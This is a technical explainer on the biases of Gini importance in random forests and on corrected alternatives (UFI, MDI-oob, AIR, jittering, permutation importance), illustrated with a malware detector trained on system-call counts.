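Noise columns would get positive scores even if every column had the same number of distinct values. The software measures each fall in impurity on the in-bag rows, and the algorithm chose the split because it separated the classes well on those same rows. For a noise column, that separation is due to chance and would disappear on new rows, but the score includes it in full. Since the fall at a split can't be negative, these chance gains add up across splits instead of canceling out.

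scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example in the library's documentation, demonstrates this on the passengers of the Titanic. The forest predicts who survived from columns such as sex, age and fare, along with two columns of random values. One contains a different number for every passenger, and the other contains one of three categories. The forest classified all the training passengers correctly, and 81.4% of the test passengers. By Gini importance, the random number was among the most important columns. The random category scored much lower, but above zero. Cardinality explains the difference between the two, and scoring on the training rows explains why either has any importance at all.

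The example then requires at least 20 passengers in each leaf. Accuracy fell to 81.0% on the training passengers but rose slightly to 83.2% on the test passengers. So the deeper splits in the original forest had not helped it predict survival, but each had added to some column's score.

A noise column's score depends mainly on how many times the trees split on it. If a split divides a group without regard to class, impurity falls on average by G(t)/(N(t) − 1), which is tiny in a large group. Gini importance multiplies this fall by N(t)/N, so the group's size nearly cancels, leaving about G(t)/N. For equally mixed groups, a chance split of 1,000 rows therefore adds about as much to the score as a chance split of ten rows.

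Most splits are deep in the tree. If every split divided its group evenly, each level would have twice as many groups as the one above and would add about twice as much importance from noise. Each split also adds more than an arbitrary threshold would on average, because the algorithm chooses the best threshold, and the excess is greatest for columns with many thresholds. Near the bottom of a branch, a flag has often become constant, while a count usually still has different values to split on.

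Li and colleagues derived a bound on the total score of all the noise columns in a tree. With n rows, p columns, at least m rows in each leaf and at most d levels, the expected total is no more than

C·d·log(np)/m

where C is a constant that they do not specify. The bound holds for any tree within these limits, however it chooses its splits. It shows how the noise credit scales: doubling the minimum leaf size halves the bound, and adding columns raises it only slowly. If every column has a limited number of categories, log p replaces log(np). For Merilehto's table, log(np) is 16.5 and log p is 4.1, which suggests a considerable advantage for flags, although the constants need not be the same.

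The proof assumes that the outcome is a bounded function of the informative columns plus normally distributed noise. The noise columns must be independent of one another and of the informative columns, and for the main bound they must also be continuous. The bound applies to trees grown on samples drawn without replacement, but not to trees grown on bootstrap samples. Li and colleagues showed that the bound is nearly tight. If the outcome is pure noise and the leaves are not too small, some tree gives the noise columns a total importance of at least log p/(C·m).

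They also simulated 200 rows with the same five kinds of column that Strobl and colleagues used, and made the flag informative. The scores of the noise columns dropped sharply as the minimum leaf size increased from 1 to 50, and rose as the maximum tree depth increased from one level to 20.

Their next simulation resembles call counts more closely. It used 1,000 rows and 50 columns of whole numbers. The first column took the values 0 and 1, the second took 0 to 2, and so on up to 0 to 50 in the last. Five of the first ten columns determined the probability of each class, so the informative columns all had few distinct values, which is the hardest case for Gini importance. With fully grown trees, a randomly chosen informative column outscored a randomly chosen noise column only 12% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. With at least 100 rows in each leaf, the figure was 63%.

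Larger leaves also helped when all the columns were continuous. Li and colleagues took 80 measurements at 3,912 places in the fruit fly's genome, simulated a label that depended on five of them, and shuffled the values of the others to remove any connection. The informative columns outscored the noise columns 60% of the time in fully grown trees and 88% of the time with at least 100 rows per leaf. Differences in cardinality probably had little effect here, so most of the improvement must have come from removing splits that fitted noise.

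Shallow trees give less credit to noise, but they still divide it unfairly among the columns. Li and Melikechi's second theorem shows that the continuous columns still get all of it in trees of limited depth with large groups. Li and colleagues expect the noise credit to be very small if each leaf contains more than about √n rows, which would be 500 runs for Merilehto's training set. But that set has fewer than 8,000 benign programs, so leaves of that size could prevent the forest from recognising the less common kinds.

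His error rates give a rough estimate of the noise in a real detector's scores. The forest misclassified about 630 of the 83,511 held-out programs, or 0.75%. If no detector could do better with these counts, the impurity that the counts can't explain would be between 0.0075 and 0.015, or 13% to 25% of the root impurity of 0.06. Fully grown trees assign all of this impurity to one column or another. The true figure would be lower if a better detector is possible. It could also be higher, because each tree also fits chance patterns that would disappear with more data.

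### The ceiling on rare calls

A call that few programs make can't score highly, even if it is conclusive when it occurs. Suppose that half the runs are malware, and that a call occurs in a share q of all runs, every one of them malicious. Splitting on this call at the root gives a pure group of malware. On the other side, the malware share is (0.5 − q)/(1 − q). The fall in impurity is

δ = 0.5·q/(1 − q)

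For q = 2%, this is 0.0102 out of a root impurity of 0.5. The call therefore gets at most about 2% of the total importance from a split at the root, even though it never occurs in a benign program.

A split on the call can contribute more further down the tree. It contributes most in a branch where other splits have already removed all the other malware, leaving only these runs and all the benign ones. The split then contributes 0.038, or nearly 8% of the total, which is the most a flag for the call can contribute in a whole tree. More likely, other columns have already separated many of these runs, so the flag contributes less.

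The ceiling depends strongly on the mix of classes. If the malware share is p, a call that only malware makes can remove this fraction of the root impurity:

q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))

In Merilehto's table, 97% of runs are malware. A malware-only call that occurs in 2% of all runs can therefore remove only 0.06% of the Gini impurity at the root, and one that occurs in half of all runs can remove only 3%. But a call that occurs in 2% of all runs, all of them benign, can remove 66%, because it picks out two thirds of the benign runs. In a table this lopsided, a call can score highly at the root only if its presence or absence picks out benign runs. A researcher could therefore mistake top-ranked calls that are characteristic of benign programs for calls characteristic of malware.

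Boulesteix, Bender and colleagues (2011), in *Random forest Gini importance favors SNPs with large minor allele frequency*, studied rare values in genetic data. An SNP is a position in the genome where people differ by one letter. Everyone has zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter, so to the forest an SNP is a count with three possible values, much like a call that a program makes at most twice. In each simulated data set there were 200 SNPs, in which the rarer letter had a frequency of 5%, 10%, 25% or 40%. Most were unrelated to the simulated disease. In some of the others, each copy of the rarer letter multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5, and in the rest by 3. With 500 people per data set, the median Gini scores were as follows:

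| Frequency of the rarer letter | Unrelated | Odds × 1.5 | Odds × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |

An unrelated SNP with a common variant scored about as high as one with a rare variant that tripled the odds of the disease, and much higher than one with a rare variant that raised them by half. The ranking was worse with 10,000 people. Every SNP with a variant frequency of 40% ranked above every SNP with a variant frequency of 5%, whether or not they were related to the disease.

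Most of this bias came from the bottom of the trees. With 10,000 people and only unrelated SNPs, the first three levels split on SNPs of all four frequencies about equally often. From the fourth level on, the trees split increasingly often on the common variants, and beyond about the 25th level they almost never split on an SNP with a frequency of 5% or 10%. Small groups often contain nobody with the rarer letter, so the SNP's column is constant and the tree can't split on it. Extra data can't prevent this, because fully grown trees end in small groups however many rows they start with. When Boulesteix and colleagues limited the trees to a single split, the bias nearly disappeared at 10,000 people.

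The same is true of rare calls. A call that occurs in 2% of runs is absent from 67% of random groups of 20 runs and from 90% of random groups of five. In those groups it can't gain importance, whether from real signal or by chance, while columns with more variation still can.

Whether the low scores of rare calls are a bias depends on what importance should measure, and there is no agreed definition. Boulesteix and colleagues give two opposing answers for informative SNPs. If two SNPs multiply the odds of disease by the same factor, one can argue that they deserve equal scores. One can also argue that the rarer SNP should score lower, because it distinguishes fewer people and so contains less information about the population. Boulesteix and colleagues found that permutation importance also favours the common variants when the SNPs are informative, even when logistic regression replaces the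 trees.

Suppose 4% of malware makes a certain call and no benign program does. An engineer deciding which calls to log could reasonably accept the call's low score, because without this column the forest could miss at most that 4%, and it would probably catch many of them by other calls. An analyst investigating an alert would want to know about the call because its presence shows that the program is malware. Someone writing detection rules would also want to know, since a rule that catches 4% of malware with no false alarms is useful. Gini importance is an average over all runs, so it suits the engineer's purpose better than the other two.

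This defence doesn't apply to features unrelated to the outcome. Among the unrelated SNPs, the most common variants scored three times as high as the rarest, which is wrong under any definition of importance. Ranking an unrelated common column above an informative rare one is also wrong.

### Counts, flags and rare calls in the same table

For a group of four malware runs and one benign run, and for a root with balanced classes, the three kinds of column compare like this:

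| Column | Thresholds in a group of five | Chance that noise isolates the benign run | Largest possible share of root impurity removed by the first split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, different in every run | 4 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Flag, set in half of all runs | At most 1 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Flag, set in 2% of all runs | At most 1 | 0.02 | 2% |

Calls that programs make in bulk, such as file reads, should have the most inflated scores. Their counts can range from zero to thousands, so they offer many thresholds at the root and usually still vary in small groups. A call that a program makes once during start-up is in effect a flag, even if the table stores it as a count. A call absent from most runs and very frequent in a few has many distinct values in the full table but is constant in most small groups. How many distinct values it has in the groups where the trees do most of their splitting matters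 more than how many it has in the full table.

The recording settings also affect how many distinct counts a call can have. If the count stops after the first 50 calls of a run, as in the shortest setting that Merilehto tried, no column can have more than 51 distinct values. With a limit of 100,000 calls, a frequent call can have a different count in nearly every run. Its Gini score could therefore rise even if the longer recording contained no more information about malware.

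Merilehto's largest table, with 8,082 columns, mixes counts of single calls with counts of pairs and triples. A triple can't occur more often than any of the calls in it, so its count has a smaller range and is more often zero. If single calls ranked highest by Gini importance in this table, that would be poor evidence that the order of calls doesn't matter. The F1 scores are better evidence because they are measured on held-out programs.

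Replacing all the counts with flags would remove the differences in cardinality. For Android malware, at least, this need not reduce accuracy much, since forests trained on flags performed nearly as well as forests trained on counts. The other two problems would remain. Calls would still gain importance when fully grown trees used them to fit the training rows, to the extent that flags can separate the classes, and the maximum importance of rare calls would still be low.

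If a flag or a fairly rare call ranks near the top despite these biases, the forest probably found a real difference between the malware and the benign programs in the table. A high rank for a call with thousands of distinct counts is weaker evidence, because noise with the same cardinality might have scored nearly as well. A low rank for a rare call provides almost no evidence about whether malware uses it differently. Counting how many malicious and how many benign runs made the call would be more informative, and it takes one line of code.

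## Corrected versions of Gini importance

There are four ways to correct the biases in Gini importance: change how the trees choose their splits, measure each split on rows the tree was not trained on, subtract the score a noise column would have got, or alter the data before training. All four aim to stop noise columns with many distinct values from ranking high, but none removes the ceiling on the scores of rare calls.

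### Choosing splits by a statistical test

A conditional inference forest chooses the column and the threshold in separate steps. In each group of rows, the algorithm tests every candidate column for association with the class and takes the column with the smallest p-value. If no p-value is below a set limit, it stops splitting that group. Otherwise, it looks for the best threshold on the chosen column. A count with a thousand thresholds and a flag with one threshold each get a single test, so the extra thresholds don't make the count more likely to be chosen by chance.

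In the ten-run table, one can test whether a column's mean differs between malware and benign runs. At the root, the p-value is about 0.07 for W and 0.60 for both D and R. With a limit of 0.1, the tree splits on W. In the two resulting groups, no p-value is below 0.25, so the tree stops growing, and D and R get no importance. With a limit of 0.05, it wouldn't split at all, and W would get no importance either. (These p-values ignore the correction for testing three columns at once, which would make the test stricter.)

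The method can therefore miss real differences when data are scarce. In the bladder cancer data, Li and Melikechi found that conditional inference forests gave tumour stage a median rank of 40.5 out of 425, slightly worse than its rank of 36 in ordinary forests. The tests at every split also make the method slower than ordinary forests, and the difference grows with the number of rows. It would probably be impractical for Merilehto's 250,533 training rows. Researchers usually combine these forests with permutation importance, which strictly speaking replaces Gini importance rather than correcting it.

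### Measuring splits on out-of-bag rows

One can use a tree's out-of-bag rows to check its splits, but a useful correction has to compare these rows with what the tree learned from the in-bag rows. Computing the fall in Gini impurity on the out-of-bag rows alone has two flaws. Li and colleagues point out that this fall can't be negative either, so chance differences still add up over many splits. *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests* (Loecher, 2020) describes the other flaw. Suppose 90% of the out-of-bag rows in a group are malware, but only 20% of the in-bag rows are. The out-of-bag impurity is low, although the tree would classify the group as benign and be wrong about 90% of its out-of-bag rows.

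Zhou and Hooker do this with a score called unbiased feature importance, or UFI. It replaces the Gini impurity of a group t with

H′(t) = 1 − Σ s(c)·s′(c)

where s(c) is the share of class c among the in-bag rows and s′(c) is its share among the out-of-bag rows. This is the chance that a random in-bag row and a random out-of-bag row from the group belong to different classes. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Gini importance, including the weighting of each group by its in-bag rows.

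UFI gives a noise column an expected score of zero. If a split is unrelated to the class, the out-of-bag class shares are on average the same in the two new groups as in the old one. The in-bag shares differ between the new groups, but their weighted average equals the old group's shares, so the terms cancel. The proof requires that the column is unrelated to the class in every group the tree could form, so it doesn't cover a system call that merely tends to accompany an informative one.

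Li and colleagues' own correction, MDI-oob, starts from a different way of writing Gini importance. Follow a row down the tree and, at each split on column j, note how much the in-bag malware share rises or falls. The sum of these changes is f(x), the column's contribution to the tree's prediction for that row. For two classes, the column's unscaled Gini importance in the tree is

Imp(j, T) = (1/N) Σ f(x)·y

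where the sum runs over the N in-bag rows, and y is +1 for malware and −1 for benign programs. A column therefore scores highly if its splits move malware towards a malware verdict and benign programs away from it. MDI-oob is the same average taken over the out-of-bag rows. Computing it takes about as long as predicting those rows. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, their Python code took 3.8 seconds, while scikit-learn's compiled code took 1.4 seconds to grow the forest.

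The two scores differ in their weights. MDI-oob weights each group by its out-of-bag rows, so the terms for a noise column cancel only if the out-of-bag rows split between the branches in the same proportions as the in-bag rows. This may be why Zhou and Hooker say that MDI-oob reduces the bias but does not remove it.

Loecher proposed a family of penalised impurities. With p for the in-bag malware share and p′ for the out-of-bag share, they have the form

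α·2p′(1 − p′) + (1 − α)·2p(1 − p) + λ(p′ − p)²

The last term penalises a group if the tree's estimate fits the out-of-bag rows poorly. With α = 1/2 and λ = 1, the formula equals Zhou and Hooker's H′. With α = 1 and λ = 2, it equals twice the mean squared error of the tree's estimate on the out-of-bag rows. Loecher also showed that multiplying the out-of-bag impurity without a penalty by n/(n − 1) makes it unbiased, where n is the number of out-of-bag rows in the group. Choosing among these versions is a matter of judgement. In data on RNA editing, the scores of two continuous columns changed moderately with the penalty.

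### The ten-run tree on fresh data

The ten-run tree used all ten runs, so it has no out-of-bag rows. Suppose we record ten new runs with the same combinations of class and W as the original ten. Four malware runs and one benign run have W = 1, and one malware run and four benign runs have W = 0. D and R are above 1.5 in all ten new runs.

W's importance is still 0.18. At the root, the tree estimates a malware share of 0.5, and twice the mean squared error is 0.50. After the split on W, its estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, which match the malware shares in the fresh runs, and twice the error falls to 0.32.

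The split on D sends all five fresh runs with W = 1 to the leaf that held only malware in training. The estimated probability of malware rises from 0.8 to 1, which is right for four runs and completely wrong for the benign one. The mean squared error, multiplied by two, rises from 0.32 to 0.40. Since half the runs reach this split, D scores 0.5 × (0.32 − 0.40) = −0.04. R also scores −0.04, because its split sets the estimate to 0 for all five runs with W = 0, and one of them is malware.

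| How the splits are measured | W | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity, original runs | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gini impurity, fresh runs | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the squared error, fresh runs | 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| MDI-oob formula, fresh runs | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The table shows that the squared-error version and MDI-oob can differ on fresh runs, even in sign, although Loecher later described them as equivalent. MDI-oob still gives D a positive score because the tree's greater confidence about the four malware runs adds more to the score than the benign run subtracts. UFI is undefined here because no fresh run reached the two small leaves, which therefore have no out-of-bag shares. Software that computes UFI needs a rule for such leaves, which must be common in fully grown trees.

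The 0.06 is due to chance in these ten runs. If D is noise, we'd expect about one fresh run in five to fall below 1.5 whatever its class, the same share as in the original group. With many such runs, D's MDI-oob score would be zero. Its squared-error score would be −0.16, the negative of the 0.16 it gained on the original runs. This is why Zhou and Hooker say that squared error on its own over-corrects. When the outcome is a number, they add the in-bag and out-of-bag falls, which cancel on average for a noise column.

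A negative score means that splitting on the column made the tree's estimates worse on new runs. Gini importance can't show this, since no split lowers it. Negative scores also help readers judge the positive ones. With an unbiased score, noise columns should fall on both sides of zero, so if several calls score around −0.01, a call that scores +0.01 may also be noise. Loecher suggests setting negative scores to zero if they are hard to communicate, but readers then can't make this comparison.

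Negative scores from the squared-error version need more careful interpretation, because even a useful column can get one. This can happen when a column has one good split near the root and hundreds of poor ones further down. In Loecher's analysis of the Titanic passengers, the many splits on age that did not generalize outweighed the valid ones.

### Subtracting the score of a noise column

Another approach measures the importance a column would get if it were unrelated to the class, and subtracts that from the column's actual importance. Marco Sandri and Paola Zuccolotto did this in 2008 by adding a shuffled copy of every column to the table. A copy has the same distinct values as the original, so it gets the same advantage from them. But the copies double the width of the table, and Sandri and Zuccolotto averaged over 300 forests when working with real data.

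Actual impurity reduction, or AIR, by Nembrini and colleagues, gets a similar result from one forest:

1. Before training, draw one random reordering of the rows.
2. At each split, draw the group of candidate columns from a list that contains every column twice, once in its original order and once reordered.
3. If the best split uses an original column, add the fall in impurity to that column's score. If it uses a reordered column, subtract the fall from the score of the column it came from.

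The software looks up the reordered values as needed instead of storing a second table. On data with 380,157 genetic columns, growing the forest and computing the scores took 536 seconds with AIR and 439 seconds with ordinary Gini importance. In simulations with no informative columns, AIR was centred on zero for columns with 2 to 30 categories and for both rare and common genetic variants.

AIR reduces the forest's accuracy, because some of the splits use reordered columns and are useless for prediction. Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest to make predictions. The AIR ranking therefore describes a different forest from the one used as a detector.

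Since AIR scores of noise columns are symmetric around zero, one can also use the scores to compute p-values. The procedure combines the negative scores with their absolute values and any zeros, and treats the result as the distribution of scores for noise. A column's p-value is the share of this distribution above its own score. This requires many noise columns. If 20 of Merilehto's 59 calls scored below zero, the distribution would have only 40 values, and the smallest p-value above zero would be 0.025, too coarse for testing 59 calls.

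With so few columns, shuffling the class labels is a practical alternative. After each shuffle, one grows a new forest and records every column's Gini importance, repeating this perhaps a hundred times. A column's p-value is the share of shuffles in which it scored at least as high as with the real labels. Comparing each column with its own scores under shuffled labels accounts for differences in cardinality.

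When trees are fully grown, their unscaled scores add up to the root impurity whether the labels are real or shuffled. The differences between each column's real score and its average null score therefore add up to about zero, so if strong columns have positive differences, others must have negative ones. A weakly informative call can easily score below its own null average, because the strong calls in the real forest leave less impurity for it to remove. AIR largely avoids this problem because the reordered columns are candidates for splits in the same forest as the informative ones.

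Li and colleagues and Loecher both compared several corrections on the simulation with 50 columns of whole numbers, in which the informative columns all have few distinct values. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random informative column outscores a random noise column. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. These are the results for classification with fully grown trees:

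| Score | Li and colleagues | Loecher |
|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gini impurity on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| The same, times n/(n − 1) | – | 0.66 |
| AIR | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | – |
| UFI | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | – |
| UFI, times n/(n − 1) | – | 0.92 |

The 0.92 in the last row is misleading. Loecher's earlier paper found that this adjustment makes UFI biased, with scores that depend on the number of categories. The adjustment inflates the impurity of small groups most, so it should lower the scores of columns that the trees split on often, near the leaves. In this simulation those are mostly noise columns, so the bias happens to help. It could hurt if an informative call had many distinct counts.

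AIR did better in Zhou and Hooker's own test, which had ten columns and 1,000 rows. Only the yes-or-no column was informative, and it shifted the class probability only from 45% to 55%. With trees ten levels deep, Gini importance ranked this column last every time. Its average rank was 1.69 by UFI, 1.88 by conditional inference forests and 1.93 by AIR.

Even an unbiased score is correct only on average. Nembrini and colleagues, Zhou and Hooker, and Loecher all found that the scores of noise columns vary more when the columns have more distinct values, so the highest-scoring noise column in any single ranking will often be one with many distinct values.

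### Adding noise to the data

Li and Melikechi's remedy, jittering, gives all columns the same number of thresholds. One codes the categories as whole numbers, adds an independent random number between −δ and δ to every value, and trains the forest as usual. As long as δ is below 0.5, the categories don't overlap. Li and Melikechi used δ = 0.0001, and varying it over several orders of magnitude barely changed the results. One can add the noise once before training or redraw it for every tree. On 51 public data sets, jittering left the prediction error essentially unchanged.

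After jittering, the two equally informative columns in the earlier example both score 1/2, instead of 2/3 and 1/3. Unlike an ordinary flag, a jittered one still varies within each group after the tree splits on it, so the tree can split on it again, and it gets its share of the importance that comes from fitting noise.

Jittering therefore makes the ranking fairer by dividing the credit for noise more evenly among the features, but it doesn't remove that credit. A column of pure noise still gets a positive score, whereas UFI and AIR give it a score of zero on average.

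Li and Melikechi tested jittering on the simulated tables described earlier, in which five of 25 continuous columns and five of 25 yes-or-no columns are informative. The outcome was a number, and noise made up half its variance in the independent settings. In the correlated settings, each continuous column was paired with a yes-or-no column, with a correlation of 0.71. The continuous columns affected the outcome either linearly or along a bell-shaped curve. Each AUC is an average over 100 trials:

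| Score | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Jittering once | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Jittering for each tree | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| UFI | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The AUC of 0.80 for ordinary Gini importance is worse than it looks, because a ranking that put every continuous column above every yes-or-no column, but was perfect within each kind, would have an AUC of 0.75. One-time jittering beat UFI by 0.02 to 0.03. This difference is probably real, since results varied by about 0.05 to 0.07 between trials and there were 100 trials, but it is too small to be a reason to choose one method over the other.

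Nearly all the scores were lower in the correlated settings than in the matching independent ones (conditional inference forests scored 0.82 in both nonlinear settings). This is partly because the test counts a column as informative only if it has its own effect on the outcome. A continuous column with no such effect still helps to predict the outcome if its yes-or-no partner has one, but a forest that uses the continuous column gets a lower score.

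Li and Melikechi also tested whether jittering helps to decide how many columns to keep. They took seven public data sets, added a shuffled copy of every column, and ran a selection procedure designed to keep false discoveries to 10% on average. In chemical data with 41 columns, the procedure selected an average of 14.7 shuffled copies with ordinary Gini importance and none with jittered forests. In thyroid disease data with 25 columns, the averages were 9.8 and 0.2.

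### What current software offers

Scikit-learn has no corrected version of Gini importance. The June release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) don't mention one. As of July, the forest code in scikit-learn (2026) still returns the ordinary score, with a warning about columns with many distinct values and a reference to permutation importance. Jittering is the easiest correction for scikit-learn users, since it needs no change to the library. Zhou and Hooker have published code for their score, as have Li and colleagues.

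R users have more choice. The ranger package computes AIR and its p-values, and party and partykit grow conditional inference forests. Loecher's package rfVarImpOOB calculates penalised impurities for forests grown with randomForest, though he describes it as slow. According to Sun's *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure*, tree.interpreter computes MDI-oob.

### Counts that are mostly zero

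In a table of call counts, many columns are zero in most runs and very large in a few. None of the papers that introduced these methods tests them on system calls, so most of the advice below is inferred from how the methods work.

The nearest evidence is from US census data that Zhou and Hooker used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Two of the columns, capital gains and capital losses, are zero for most people. When they added a column of random numbers, Gini importance ranked it third, while UFI, AIR and conditional inference forests all gave it a score close to zero. The corrections therefore worked for a noise column in a table with sparse columns, but the result doesn't show whether they ranked the sparse columns correctly.

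For a detector already in use, UFI or MDI-oob seems the best choice, because both score the splits of the existing forest, while the other corrections require growing a different one. Very large call counts cause no difficulty, since trees use only the order of the values. Rare calls can be a problem in small data sets. If a call occurs in eight runs, each tree has only about three of them out-of-bag. In Merilehto's training set, a call that occurs in 2% of runs would have about 1,800.

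Malware data pose another problem for out-of-bag scores. Samples from the same malware family can produce nearly identical rows, so many out-of-bag rows may nearly duplicate in-bag rows. A split that fits a quirk of one family would then also improve predictions on the out-of-bag rows and still add to its feature's importance. Zhou and Hooker note that UFI can also be computed on a separate test set, so one could keep whole families out of training and compute it on them.

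AIR suits sparse columns because the reordered column has the same zeros and few large values. In Nembrini and colleagues' simulations, it was centred on zero even for flags set in only 5% of rows. But AIR uses a single reordering for the whole forest. If a call occurs in eight runs, the reordering may by chance assign nearly all of its counts to malware, and this affects every tree. Averaging over several forests with different reorderings should help.

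Li and Melikechi jittered only categorical columns, and their yes-or-no columns were evenly balanced, so their benchmark doesn't cover rare calls. Equalising the number of thresholds in a table of counts would require jittering every column. A rare call could then gain importance from splits among its zeros, which would differ only by the added noise, so a rise in its rank after jittering wouldn't be enough to show that it is informative.

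The noise must also be large enough for the software to register it. Scikit-learn stores the columns as 32-bit numbers, which are too coarse to represent a change of 0.0001 in a count above 2,048. A δ of 0.4 would avoid this and still keep neighbouring counts apart.

Of these methods, only conditional inference forests are sensitive to the size of the largest counts. If the test compares means, one run with 2,000 file reads can outweigh hundreds of runs with zero or one. Replacing the counts with their ranks or logarithms before training would reduce this effect.

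## Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one column's values among the rows worsens a forest's predictions. Gini importance and its corrected versions score the forest's splits, but permutation importance uses only the predictions, so it works for any kind of model and on rows the forest has never seen.

### Scoring, shuffling and scoring again

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the algorithm for a trained model and a table of rows:

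1. Compute the model's performance s on the table, for example its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the values of column j among the rows, leaving the other columns and the labels as they are.
3. Compute the performance on the altered table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, K times in all, to get s(1) to s(K).
5. Report the mean loss and the spread of the K losses.

The column's importance is the mean loss:

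Imp(j) = s − (1/K) Σ s(k)

Permutation importance scores don't add up to a fixed total, and a score can be negative. By default, Debian's copy of scikit-learn's *_permutation_importance.py* shuffles each column five times and uses the model's own performance measure, which is accuracy for a random forest classifier.

The method requires no retraining, only many predictions. Shuffling each of Merilehto's 59 columns five times takes 295 passes through the 83,511 held-out rows. His table of 8,082 columns would take about 40,000 passes. The manual page *permutation importance* for ELI5, another Python library, recommends the method mainly for tables without a huge number of columns.

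In the ten-run example, D and R exceed 1.5 in all ten fresh runs, so the tree labels every run with W = 1 malware and every run with W = 0 benign. These labels are correct for eight runs, an accuracy of 0.8. Shuffling D or R changes no labels. After shuffling W, each run is equally likely to have a 1 or a 0, so accuracy averages 0.5 and the importance of W is 0.3, the drop in accuracy.

| Score | W | D | R |
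|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance, scaled | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Permutation importance, original runs | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Permutation importance, fresh runs | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The tree has an accuracy of 1 on the original runs. Its split on D depends on a single value, the 1 for B1. Nine in ten shuffles move this value to another run, so the tree misclassifies B1 and sometimes a malware run. Permutation importance therefore gives D and R credit for patterns that the tree memorised, though much less than Gini importance does.

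The accuracy also varies widely around its mean from shuffle to shuffle. With ten runs, the accuracy after one shuffle of W has a standard deviation of 0.17, and about one shuffle in ten leaves the accuracy at 0.8 or higher. Someone who shuffled W only once could easily conclude that W doesn't matter. The average of five shuffles still has a standard error of 0.07.

### Why noise columns score zero on average

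If a column is unrelated to the class and to all the other columns, shuffling it doesn't change the forest's expected performance on unseen rows, because the shuffled values are just as plausible as the original ones. Its expected permutation importance is therefore zero, no matter how many distinct values it has or how often the trees split on it.

Permutation importance doesn't measure the damage that splits on a noise column can do to the forest's accuracy, because they do the same damage with shuffled values as with the original ones. *Random forest variable importance in R*, a 2026 DataScience+ post that an AI wrote without human editing, gives an example. It predicts the energy use of 2,583 buildings in Chicago from five real columns and four noise columns. Impurity-based importance ranked a noise column with 50 categories second of the nine. Permutation importance scored all four noise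 columns slightly below zero and ranked them below every real one. Yet adding them had reduced the share of variance that the forest explained on out-of-bag rows from 35.3% to 26.6%.

The argument depends on computing permutation importance on rows the forest was not trained on. In scikit-learn's Titanic example, both random columns scored close to zero on the test passengers, while sex and ticket class scored highest. On the training passengers, the random columns scored clearly higher, because the forest had used them to memorise who survived.

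The column must also be unrelated to the other columns, because shuffling it otherwise creates unrealistic rows. However, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) found that these rows distorted a random forest's scores much less than those of other models.

Even when these conditions hold, the score is zero only on average. As with the corrected Gini scores, it should vary more for noise columns with many distinct values. In simulations, Strobl and colleagues still found permutation scores from ordinary forests unreliable when columns had different numbers of categories. They got reliable scores only from conditional inference forests grown on samples drawn without replacement.

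Permutation importance also does not correct the forest itself. If the trees neglected an informative flag because uninformative counts happened to offer better splits during training, shuffling the flag will reduce accuracy only slightly. The low score then accurately reflects how little the forest relies on the flag, but it is a poor guide to how useful the flag is for detecting malware.

Permutation importance still has a low upper limit for rare calls, because shuffling changes few rows. If a share q of runs made a call, shuffling its flag changes the value in about 2q(1 − q) of the rows. For a call that occurs in 2% of runs, this is 3.9%, so accuracy can't fall by more than 0.039 on average, even if every changed value produces a new error.

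### Out-of-bag and held-out rows

The original version needs no test set. Breiman shuffled a column among each tree's out-of-bag rows, collected the trees' predictions for every row, and reported the percentage by which the forest's error rate rose. In one of his examples, a forest predicts the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as one trained on all 16.

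The R package randomForest now computes permutation importance tree by tree. According to its manual, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, by Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, it computes each tree's error on that tree's out-of-bag rows before and after shuffling a column, then averages the differences over the trees. A tree that never splits on the column contributes zero.

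The two calculations can give very different numbers. Suppose 95 of 100 trees classify a run correctly, and shuffling a column reduces this to 65. The majority is still right, so the forest's error doesn't change, but the average accuracy of the trees on this run falls by 0.30. Scores computed tree by tree therefore include changes that don't alter the forest's vote. They also describe the individual trees, which are less accurate than the forest the detector uses.

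A held-out set tests the whole forest and, as with UFI, can consist of malware families kept out of training. Out-of-bag rows make better use of scarce data. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026), a study of galaxy sizes, computes both versions alongside impurity-based importance, so readers can see whether a ranking depends on which measure is used.

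### Raw scores, standardised scores and their spread

By default, randomForest divides each column's mean loss by its standard error over the trees:

z = mean loss / (σ/√T)

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss between trees and T is the number of trees. In *randomForest*, a 2010 thread on R's mailing list, a contributor recalls Breiman's reason for this. He had found that it greatly reduced the bias from differing numbers of possible splits. That makes sense if noise columns with many thresholds have more variable scores, since a larger σ then lowers their z.

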